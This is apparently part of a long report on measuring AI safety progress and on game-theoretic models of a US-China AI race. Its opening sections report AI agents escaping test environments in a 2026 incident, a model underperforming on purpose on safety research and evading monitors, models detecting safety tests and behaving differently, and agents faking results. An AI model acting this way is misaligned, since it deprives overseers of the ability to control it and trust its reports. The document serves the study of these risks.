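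So the incident was partly a failure to adopt known methods, even inside the company that had developed them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI has since tightened its controls and paused some training. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

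### Results since October

Capabilities have continued to grow quickly. By 19 November, 11 weeks after the first Astra, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*. At that pace, a safety method that takes six months to develop and test would arrive at least one model late. Earlier that month, Anthropic had warned prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as quoted in *AI #193*. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose every risk, so the warning is not a measurement of Anthropic's progress.

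Faster AI research could also help safety, if models do safety work as willingly and as well as other work. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in November, in *AI #194*, that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A model may do badly because it lacks the skill, which developers can work on, or because it is underperforming on purpose, which would undermine any plan to hand alignment research to it. OpenAI's own tests had already shown that Astra can underperform on purpose without being detected when told to do so.

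### Why progress is hard to measure

A model's safety score can rise simply because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability and found the single combination of scores that best separated the models. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test.

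MT-Bench scores how well a model's answers match human preferences, and researchers at the time used it as a test of alignment. Its scores had a 79% correlation with capability. By comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams, which are meant to measure the same thing, have a correlation of about 82%. Arena scores had a 62% correlation with capability. Stanford's AI Index uses Arena scores to compare American and Chinese models, so they have served as evidence of both safety and capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test a good one.

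Later work has dealt with part of this problem. Chen and colleagues compare each model with itself before and after a short training run, so the improvement can't come from switching to a larger model. However, they test general ability only for losses, so a method that made the model slightly more capable would pass.

Models' ability to recognise safety tests has also become a more serious problem since 2024. OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect these tests and adapt their answers, according to a report by The Decoder summarised on the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. A model that behaves better only when it recognises a test will score higher on safety without being any safer in use. In the experiment on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested, but this safeguard works only if researchers can detect that awareness.

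Developers also produce most of the evidence about their own models. OpenAI rated Astra, and Claude models both did the research in Anthropic's study and checked it for cheating. Companies sometimes report problems with their own models, and the most worrying findings about Astra came from OpenAI. But outsiders usually see only what a company publishes. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research who examined the Hugging Face incident had six days on OpenAI's premises. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

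METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted, nobody can tell from this count whether behaviour is getting better or worse. Closer access for outside evaluators might help, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since begun to let some of them work inside the company.

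### Safety methods that raise capability

Some methods make a model both safer and more useful. A common way to align a chat model is to ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce more answers like the ones they choose. People tend to prefer correct and intelligent answers, so the training rewards competence along with good behaviour. Ren and colleagues describe an argument from critics that this amounts to "business alignment", because many of the preferences concern tasks such as writing code and summarising documents.

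OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident may have a similar effect. The company is training agents to stay within their instructions over long tasks and to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. Customers also want such agents and would trust them with longer, more valuable work. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers are another example. They search for training methods that raise a set of test scores, and someone could replace the safety tests with capability tests. Anthropic has published the code so that others can use it to align their models.

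Other methods use resources without making the model more capable. OpenAI says monitoring Astra for misbehaviour takes significant computing power. Some techniques that make models harder to attack also improve safety without necessarily raising general capability. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety test scores would correlate with capability, and recommend that researchers measure and report the correlation.

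In the earlier invented example, the developer's frontier is ten points beyond its safety range. A method that extends the range by five points but raises the frontier by three narrows the gap by only two. That is still an improvement, but counting successful safety papers would overstate it. The example doesn't cover whether such a method also makes rivals hurry.

### Should people attempt alignment now?

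Yudkowsky and Soares want to leave alignment to enhanced humans. They believe the problem is solvable in principle, but only by people so intelligent that they never talk themselves into a plan that will fail. Carlsmith wants technical work to continue with or without a halt.

The Hugging Face incident gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's low opinion of present-day judgement. OpenAI didn't switch on useful monitors it had, and it didn't follow up on warnings. But people later found those mistakes and began to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about superintelligence, where a mistake could leave nobody able to correct it. Repairs to small models barely test that claim, so the successes of 2026 don't refute it, and the failures don't establish it either.

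Their plan also requires a long halt. Carlsmith expects that improving human brains biologically would take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Copying a human brain into software could produce faster researchers, but he thinks this is still a long way off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. The enhanced researchers would probably still have to experiment on real AI systems at some point, and they might seek power for themselves.

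Better algorithms would make a halt harder to maintain. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in about four and a half years. A halt would probably slow this progress, but it would have to stretch the halving time to about 18 months to hold off such a project for ten years. Automated research could instead shorten the halving time.

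Carlsmith's own position depends on using a shorter period of restraint well, which he thinks means getting AI to do much of the alignment research safely. Chen and colleagues' results support him where researchers can measure success. For the hard cases, where researchers can't, Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and others, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous because flawed human judgement lets their errors through.

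*Alignment is not solved*, a post on the blog of Anthropic's Jan Leike, is more hopeful about a related weakness, that models may lack the judgement to pick promising research questions. It suggests letting them try many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments. This should help when models have poor judgement, but less when a model is hiding something, because every copy could hide the same thing.

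Nobody has shown that AI can safely do the most important part of alignment research, but Carlsmith's case against giving up depends only on a reasonable chance that it can. Even someone sure that only a very long ban could save humanity would have a reason to continue the research if it could help bring about such a ban, and it probably could. Safety researchers discovered that Astra could evade its monitors and helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. A government considering a ceiling would rely on findings like these to judge whether it needed one.

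## Why would rivals race when both fear catastrophe?

Rivals who both fear catastrophe can still race for two reasons. Racing may be the better choice for each of them whatever the other does, in which case only an outside change, such as an enforced agreement, will stop them. Or they would both prefer a mutual pause, but each races because it expects the other to, in which case a credible promise might be enough. People who disagree about whether the United States and China could accept a limit on AI capabilities often disagree about which of these situations the two countries are in.

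### Two games, one table

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The American research institute RAND developed the idea in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) tells the usual story of two captured criminals who can each betray the other or stay silent. In a stag hunt, each side does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who doubts his partner will go after a hare instead.

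Carlsmith argues that AI may be closer to a stag hunt, and gives an example with two countries. A country believes that if it builds superintelligence first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If its rival gets there first, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. Carlsmith doesn't put a value on what follows in each case. As an illustration, suppose the country values a world order that it leads at 1, a shared order at 0.6, an order led by its rival at 0.2 and extinction at 0. Multiplying the chance of survival by the value of the resulting order gives these payoffs:

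| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| **Country races** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.29 |

The 0.29 assumes each country has an even chance of finishing first, so it is the average of 0.50 and 0.08. If the rival pauses, the country should pause too, because 0.54 is more than 0.50. If the rival races, the country should race, because 0.29 is more than 0.08. The rival faces the same numbers, so this is a stag hunt. The two countries can't both be right that their own project is safer, but the game would be the same if they agreed that either project carried a 55% risk.

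The margin in favour of pausing is thin. If the country valued a shared order at 0.5 instead of 0.6, a joint pause would be worth only 0.45, and racing would be better whatever the rival did. Both countries would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, which would make this a prisoner's dilemma. A country that estimated the risk from its own project at 45% would also race, since racing alone would then be worth 0.55. Two governments could therefore both take extinction seriously and still disagree about which game they were playing.

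Even in the stag hunt, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 84% likely to pause too, because pausing gains it 0.04 if the rival pauses and loses it 0.21 if the rival races. That threshold depends heavily on how bad extinction is compared with defeat. If the country valued extinction at −1, the threshold would drop to 37%. Greater fear of catastrophe can therefore make up for a lack of trust, if both sides share that fear.

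Carlsmith adds that pausing could even be the only rational choice if a second racer added its own risk of catastrophe to the first's. Suppose both countries finish their systems and either system can fail independently of the other. The chance of surviving a joint race is then only 20%. If extinction is valued at −1, joining the race would be worth −0.68 and staying out −0.52, so the country should pause even if its rival didn't.

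All this assumes that both governments believe the danger is real. If one of them saw no risk and expected to win more than half the time, it would prefer a race to a joint pause. Carlsmith points out that this situation is worse than a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. He also warns that expecting a race can be self-fulfilling. A government that announces its rival will obviously race, and prepares to race as well, gives the rival a good reason to race.

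Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* from assumptions that advocates of racing tend to accept. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race would make great-power war and loss of control more likely, so states that want to survive should prefer to control the technology together. They call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

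### The first model of an AI race

Formal work on such races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of ability and can speed up by relaxing its safety precautions. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race*, the model fits any technology where the first team to develop it gets most of the benefits and teams can save time by being careless.

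The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that the danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about each other. For example, a team that learns it is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety could put it ahead, whereas a team that knew nothing about its rivals might have kept its precautions.

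The number of competitors also matters in later models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models companies that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The model suggests that mergers and binding commitments can help in some circumstances.

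Economists normally expect investors to wait when an investment's outcome is very uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a game of preemption, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will, to explain why the United States and China are investing faster while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Work at RAND leaves more room for cooperation. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding risks that build up over time to his games could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

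### When would a moratorium be in a country's interest?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how much two countries would have to fear losing control before a joint pause became stable. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, and another is Leonard Dung.

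Each country either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. Four variables determine which choice is better:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is measured against a safe victory, which counts as 1. With W at 1, a safe defeat counts as 0 and a catastrophe as −C.
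- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the winner harder to predict.

In this model, racing makes a developer faster, but one that pauses can still win. If a developer wins by racing, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built, which is catastrophic for both countries. This risk doesn't apply to a winner that paused. The four variables together lead to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Leader | Laggard |
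|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to | Pauses if it expects the leader to |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

The prisoner's dilemma is one form of preemption, and the trust case is the stag hunt. The payoff table above can't show subversion, because subversion requires unequal rivals. The leader is confident enough to be careful, but the laggard thinks it can win only by neglecting safety.

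The main condition is short enough to calculate by hand. If its rival is pausing, a country also pauses when

C ≥ W ÷ r × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × L − 1

where r is the 15% risk from racing and L is the country's chance of losing if both make the same choice. For equal rivals L is 0.5. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the condition gives a threshold of about 1.6, so a joint pause is stable if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A second formula gives the point at which a country should pause even if its rival races. The thresholds for equal rivals are:

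| Conditions | Joint pause becomes stable | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |

A smaller advantage for the winner makes defeat easier to bear, so countries have less reason to gamble. Uncertainty also reduces the incentive to gamble, because carelessness then does less to improve a country's chance of winning. A country that races against an equal but cautious rival wins 82% of the time when the uncertainty, σ, is 0.1, but only 68% of the time when it is 0.2.

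A capability gap makes pausing safer for the leader but gives the laggard less reason to join. Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both countries make the same choice. At the lower level of uncertainty, the laggard can raise its chances from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. It will therefore join a pause only if C is at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 for equal rivals. The leader will pause whatever the laggard does once C passes 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which is subversion. This is a problem for the idea that the United States should build a big lead and then propose a pause, because China might keep racing unless it is very afraid of losing control. The model doesn't measure the gap in months, so it can't be used to tell whether a seven-month lead is big enough to have this effect.

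The base table treats catastrophe as much less bad than any of these thresholds do. Extinction is 0.2 below defeat and victory is 0.8 above it, so C is only 0.25. A joint pause is stable there mainly because racing carries a 50% risk of catastrophe in Carlsmith's example, instead of 15%. So a government can favor a pause either because it thinks catastrophe is likely or because it thinks catastrophe is much worse than defeat.

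The 15% figure is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, and an earlier survey in which the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. They also note that median estimates for extinction are often around 5%. None of these figures measures how much risk a government adds by racing instead of pausing, which is the model's input. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost in speed, the threshold for a stable pause between equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9.

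Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see loss of control as more costly. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, signed by more than 30,000 people, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries, and American opinion polls. More recently, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher who had an AI agent look for polls, reports that in February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But public worry is not the same as a government's estimate of the cost of losing control. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the evidence from Roussel and colleagues includes no Chinese polls or national measures.

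The model also leaves out some things that matter to governments. Countries choose only once, so they can't watch each other and respond. Each country acts as a single player, although an American president has to think about the next election. And a country can't choose to keep developing AI while spending more on safety, as many people want. Roussel and colleagues expect this third option to be rational only under very specific circumstances, but they haven't modelled it. They point to a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which allows for both kinds of game and accounts for the profits countries make along the way.

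### The case for racing, and the time it takes from safety

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing before arguing against it. Its first premise is that developers will soon be able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. On this view, whoever controls AGI while others don't would have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take control over everyone else. A nation's security would then depend on who got there first, and some other country is racing or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced people in Washington, called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*).

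Advocates of racing can accept that AGI is dangerous. Their best reply is that alignment research needs powerful models, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research. They add that a small lead could become an enormous one if AI began to speed up AI research, and that racing would bring cures for diseases and faster economic growth sooner.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can accept that safety research depends on powerful models, because a slower developer reaches the same models later. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each model for safety work before a better one replaces it. They therefore make less progress at each level of capability, and less in total by the time models reach a dangerous level. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety.

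The loss from having less time with each frontier model depends on how quickly researchers learn what they can from it. If they learned 90% of it in the first six months, cutting a model's time at the frontier from a year to six months would lose only a tenth of the progress. If the important experiments took a year, nearly all of the progress would be lost. Extra time is also useful only if developers spend it on safety, and a slower company might spend it on products. Still, it is hard to see why less time with each model would help.

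Speed also makes some of the research less useful. Many safety researchers work on tests to show when a system has become too dangerous, but a developer that would lose too much by stopping gains little from knowing this. Some of the necessary work is political rather than technical. Aligned AI could still help a small group seize power, and fear of a rival's AGI could lead a country to start a war to stop its development. Laws and agreements against such dangers take time, and faster AI can't shorten that time much.

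The prize may also be smaller than advocates of racing think. A decisive advantage might require being many steps ahead of a rival, not just one, and the rival could steal the leading model or copy much of its ability through distillation. An explosion in AI research might create a large enough gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that lost control of its AI would have no advantage.

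Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the dispute in payoffs whose order matters more than their size.

| What happens | Payoff on the case for racing | Payoff on their own view |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 |
| The country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The country holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in the case for racing and a stag hunt in the case against it. The argument about safety research contributes less to this difference than one might expect. Together with the other dangers of a race, it lowers the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, which doesn't change the order of the payoffs, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about the decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, which only makes it equal to the payoff for holding back together. The game becomes a stag hunt when the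 payoff for holding back together rises to 5, mostly because of the expected benefits of cooperation. The case against racing would be stronger if racing alone also meant rushing the safety work, as it does in Carlsmith's example, because the dangers would then lower that payoff too.

The hardest objection is that when a rival is already racing, most of the danger exists whatever the country does, and joining the race can at least reduce its chance of defeat. In the base table, this is the choice between 0.29 and 0.08. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race no matter what. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country can make a race less likely by not starting one, by offering to cooperate, or perhaps by threatening to sabotage the rival's project.

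Whether this reply works depends on what China is doing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought there was no real race yet, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries and companies were giving away many of their best models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium at the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues cite, point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a path to superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion. That is one company's plan. Chinese officials could make the same argument about America with better evidence, since President Trump himself has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted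 by Rendall and colleagues).

Rendall and colleagues also offer reasons for restraint to people who don't believe humans will lose control of AI. A country that starts a race may lose it. A race could also lead to war, because AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two countries might each believe they were stronger.

### What people do when they fall behind

Game theory describes what calculating players would do, but people may behave differently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race and chose each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and usually paid more right away. The race lasted at least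 five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner got 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

In the 60% group, players had good reason to want a safe race. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe development would expect about 27 each. But always playing safe left a player exposed, because a rival could beat them with a single unsafe move, at a risk of about 7%.

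People chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, but it wasn't. They added the 10% group later, and its players were more reckless than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest difference. People's scores on a separate test of risk appetite didn't predict how they played.

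The best predictor of whether a player would choose unsafe development was what the rival had just done. In one version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. When both players had just played safe, the odds of unsafe play were about a third higher for each step a player trailed. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. In a simpler analysis that didn't separate players by their recent choices, the players who were ahead seemed slightly more reckless.

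Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Even the effect of the rival's last move narrowly missed statistical significance in the analysis they had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. The effect in that analysis was less than half as large as in the most comparable later one.

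The experiment is only weak evidence about governments. The players were strangers competing for a few pounds, and 44% of them came from South Africa. More fundamentally, only a winner could suffer a setback, so players could stay safe by losing, whereas losing control of superintelligence would harm the loser of the race as much as the winner. This shared danger should make governments keener on a joint pause than the players were, but it also means that a government can't protect itself by dropping out. The players could also see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, which no government can count on. But governments can negotiate, sign agreements and punish cheating, which the players couldn't do.

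## Does progress in safety research slow a race or speed it up?

Safety research can make a race more likely by making it less frightening. If two countries are holding back because they fear losing control of what they would build, a method that reduces the danger also weakens their reason for holding back. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people who are better protected take more risks, cancelling some or all of the protection. It differs from moral hazard, where people take risks because someone else will bear the harm. The rivals would still suffer the disaster themselves, but each risky choice is less likely to cause one.

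In the last section's stag hunt, the assumed risk of extinction was 50% from the country's own project, 60% from its rival's and 10% if both paused. Suppose safety research cuts these risks to 30%, 40% and 5%, and the two sides value each kind of world order as before.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| **Country races** | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.41 |

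Each country now does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would still prefer a joint pause (0.57) to a joint race (0.41). The research has made every outcome in the table safer, but it has also turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

A joint race now carries a risk of about 35%. If the rivals would have raced anyway, the research has cut the risk from about 55% to 35%. If they would have paused, it has raised the risk from 10% to 35%. When it is unclear which they would have done, the research lowers the expected risk only if a joint pause was less than about 44% likely.

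These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the size of the improvement. If the risk from the country's own project fell only to 45%, racing alone would have a payoff of 0.55 and the game would still be a stag hunt. If research cut the risks from the two projects to 5% and 10%, even a joint race would be safer than the original pause. Progress does harm between these two cases, when racing has become safe enough to be tempting but is still very dangerous.

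The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers a little evidence on how strongly people compensate for lower risk. Players chose unsafe development only somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10% than when it was 60%. At the average rates of play, a winner in the 10% group would have had about a 6% chance of losing everything, compared with 34% in the 60% group. So the players' riskier choices offset only a small part of the reduction in risk. However, they had no joint pause to abandon, and the worst case in the table is the one where a pause breaks down.

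### When a safer weapon makes disaster more likely

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, finds a similar pattern in a longer game. Two states compete for the strategic advantage from a new technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level at the end of each period. In every period it can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most capable version offers the best chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. A state that reaches the third level can use the technology without danger, which gives both states a reason to wait.

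In one example, one state is at the second level and the other at the first, and losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster. Their behaviour depends on how dangerous the most capable version is:

| Risk each time a state deploys its most capable version | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up |
| About 17% to 20% | The laggard waits, but both use the most capable version if it catches up |
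| Below about 17% | Both use the most capable version at once |

Suppose researchers cut the risk of the most capable version from 25% to 15%. Under the paper's other assumptions, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. Even if they cut the risk to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the chance of disaster would be about 5%, slightly higher than before the research. These figures assume that the states always settle on the safest behaviour that is stable. If they were less careful than this before the research, the research would do less harm or even some good.

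Autonomous weapons may be a real case. The paper reports that major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons because they could accidentally kill civilians or escalate a crisis. Some experts expect such weapons eventually to make fewer errors than people. Before then, governments might respond to a partial improvement by deploying weapons that are still quite dangerous.

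Risk compensation is less likely between hostile rivals. Bitter rivals would deploy dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer mostly reduces the harm it does. Friendlier rivals hold back more, so they have more restraint to lose when the technology becomes safer. Someone who considers an American–Chinese race inevitable therefore has little reason to worry about risk compensation, while someone who sees a good chance of a joint pause has more. Even so, more hostility never lowers the overall risk in the model, and often raises it.

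### When safety sets the pace

Safety research can also let rivals develop AI faster while staying safe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this effect in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using a model of two companies. They ask when companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe speed without government intervention.

At each moment, each of the two companies chooses a speed of development between zero, a pause, and one, a full race. A company's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two companies' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both companies face a hazard rate that may grow with the gap, and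 a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems stay above the threshold until it rises to their level.

A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a lower rate, β. If both advance together, each company's profit grows at the rate α − β.

The simplest version has a constant hazard, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Suppose the companies are tied exactly at the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard λ. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth, and the pair gains more from pacing when

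λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

If α − β is 0.10 per year, two racing companies increase their profits by about 10% a year. When safety advances at half the speed of development (g = 0.5), pacing halves that growth, so it is worthwhile if the hazard is above 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year. When g is 0.8, pacing reduces growth by only a fifth, and the threshold drops to 0.02.

So the two kinds of safety progress have opposite effects. When the hazard above the threshold is 0.04, the companies do better by racing if g is 0.5 and by pacing if g is 0.8. But if the research also reduced that hazard to 0.01, they would do better by racing even with g at 0.8.

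### What each company will do

That comparison shows which joint outcome is better for the pair, but not what each company will choose, since one that slows down can't be sure its rival will follow. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for the game's equilibria. Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing strategy, a company that has fallen behind develops at full speed, and the leader may slow down to let it catch up. Once they are level, both can follow the threshold. A leader far above the threshold may still prefer to race, because waiting for safety would take too long.

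When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make a race from the threshold equally valuable. There are three regions:

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; the companies can't sustain pacing along the threshold |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

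The lower cutoff uses the same formula as the joint comparison, but passing it makes pacing possible, not certain. The upper cutoff is higher because a company that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival continues at full speed. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, the upper cutoff is 0.15 when g is 0.5 and 0.06 when g is 0.8. At a hazard of 0.04, faster safety progress would make pacing possible, but the companies could still get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid.

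In another of the paper's examples, a leader on the threshold, with its rival slightly behind, might lose little by trying to pace. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 for each unit of the leader's current profit. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing and about 0.370 if the rival also starts to pace. Pacing is therefore the better choice if the leader thinks the rival is at least about 17% likely to join in. The stag hunt in the last section required 84%, mainly because those countries chose once and couldn't resume racing when they saw the other side race. The 17% comes from one set of invented numbers, but the advantage of being able to respond is more general.

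Faster safety progress favours pacing throughout the model. So does patience, because a race becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, as the frontier moves further from the threshold. But even very fast safety progress may not rule out a race. If the hazard is constant, both cutoffs fall towards zero as g approaches one (that is, as safety progress comes close to matching the speed of development), so almost any danger rules out a race. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the distance between the frontier and the threshold, a race increases that distance only slowly when g is close to one, and the danger stays small for a long time. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium however close g is to one.

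Fudenberg and Koh treat g as fixed, so the companies neither pay for safety research nor slow it down by racing. If a race draws researchers and computing power away from safety, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, it would lower g and make a return to pacing harder. The companies also share a threshold, as if every safety method were available to both at once. In a disaster, each company loses only its own profits. Companies that cared about everyone else's losses would have more reason to pace. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, though governments don't maximise profits.

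### The safety tax

A developer may know how to make its system safer but choose not to, because the safer version costs more or performs worse. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the term "safety tax", taken from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. The computing power OpenAI uses to monitor Astra is an example.

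In the model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which improves the odds of avoiding a disaster. The tax sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If the tax is 1, a system with 1% more performance has 1% lower odds of avoiding disaster unless its developer puts more compute into safety.

Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute that developers spend on them, and every developer doubles its spending on both. If the tax is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16%. If the tax is 0.5, they rise by about 19%. At a tax of 1, they stay the same. Safety research that cut the tax from 1.5 to 0.5 would therefore make developers safer, rather than less safe, as chips got cheaper and developers grew more powerful.

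Research that made safety easier to scale would also change the case for limiting compute. Jensen and colleagues find that when competitors are identical, making compute more expensive improves safety only if safety is harder to scale than performance. If safety is easier to scale, higher prices make a disaster more likely, because developers spend less on safety and the lower performance does little to offset that. The model changes the price of compute rather than capping training runs, so it doesn't test a ceiling directly. But it does suggest that a ceiling is most useful while safety is still hard to scale.

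The tax can even be negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that drove well except for occasional crashes, so the manufacturer has to make it safe in order to sell it. Many methods that raise both safety and capability are like this. Companies will adopt them without a treaty or a law, but these methods give them no reason to slow down.

### What rivals learn about each other

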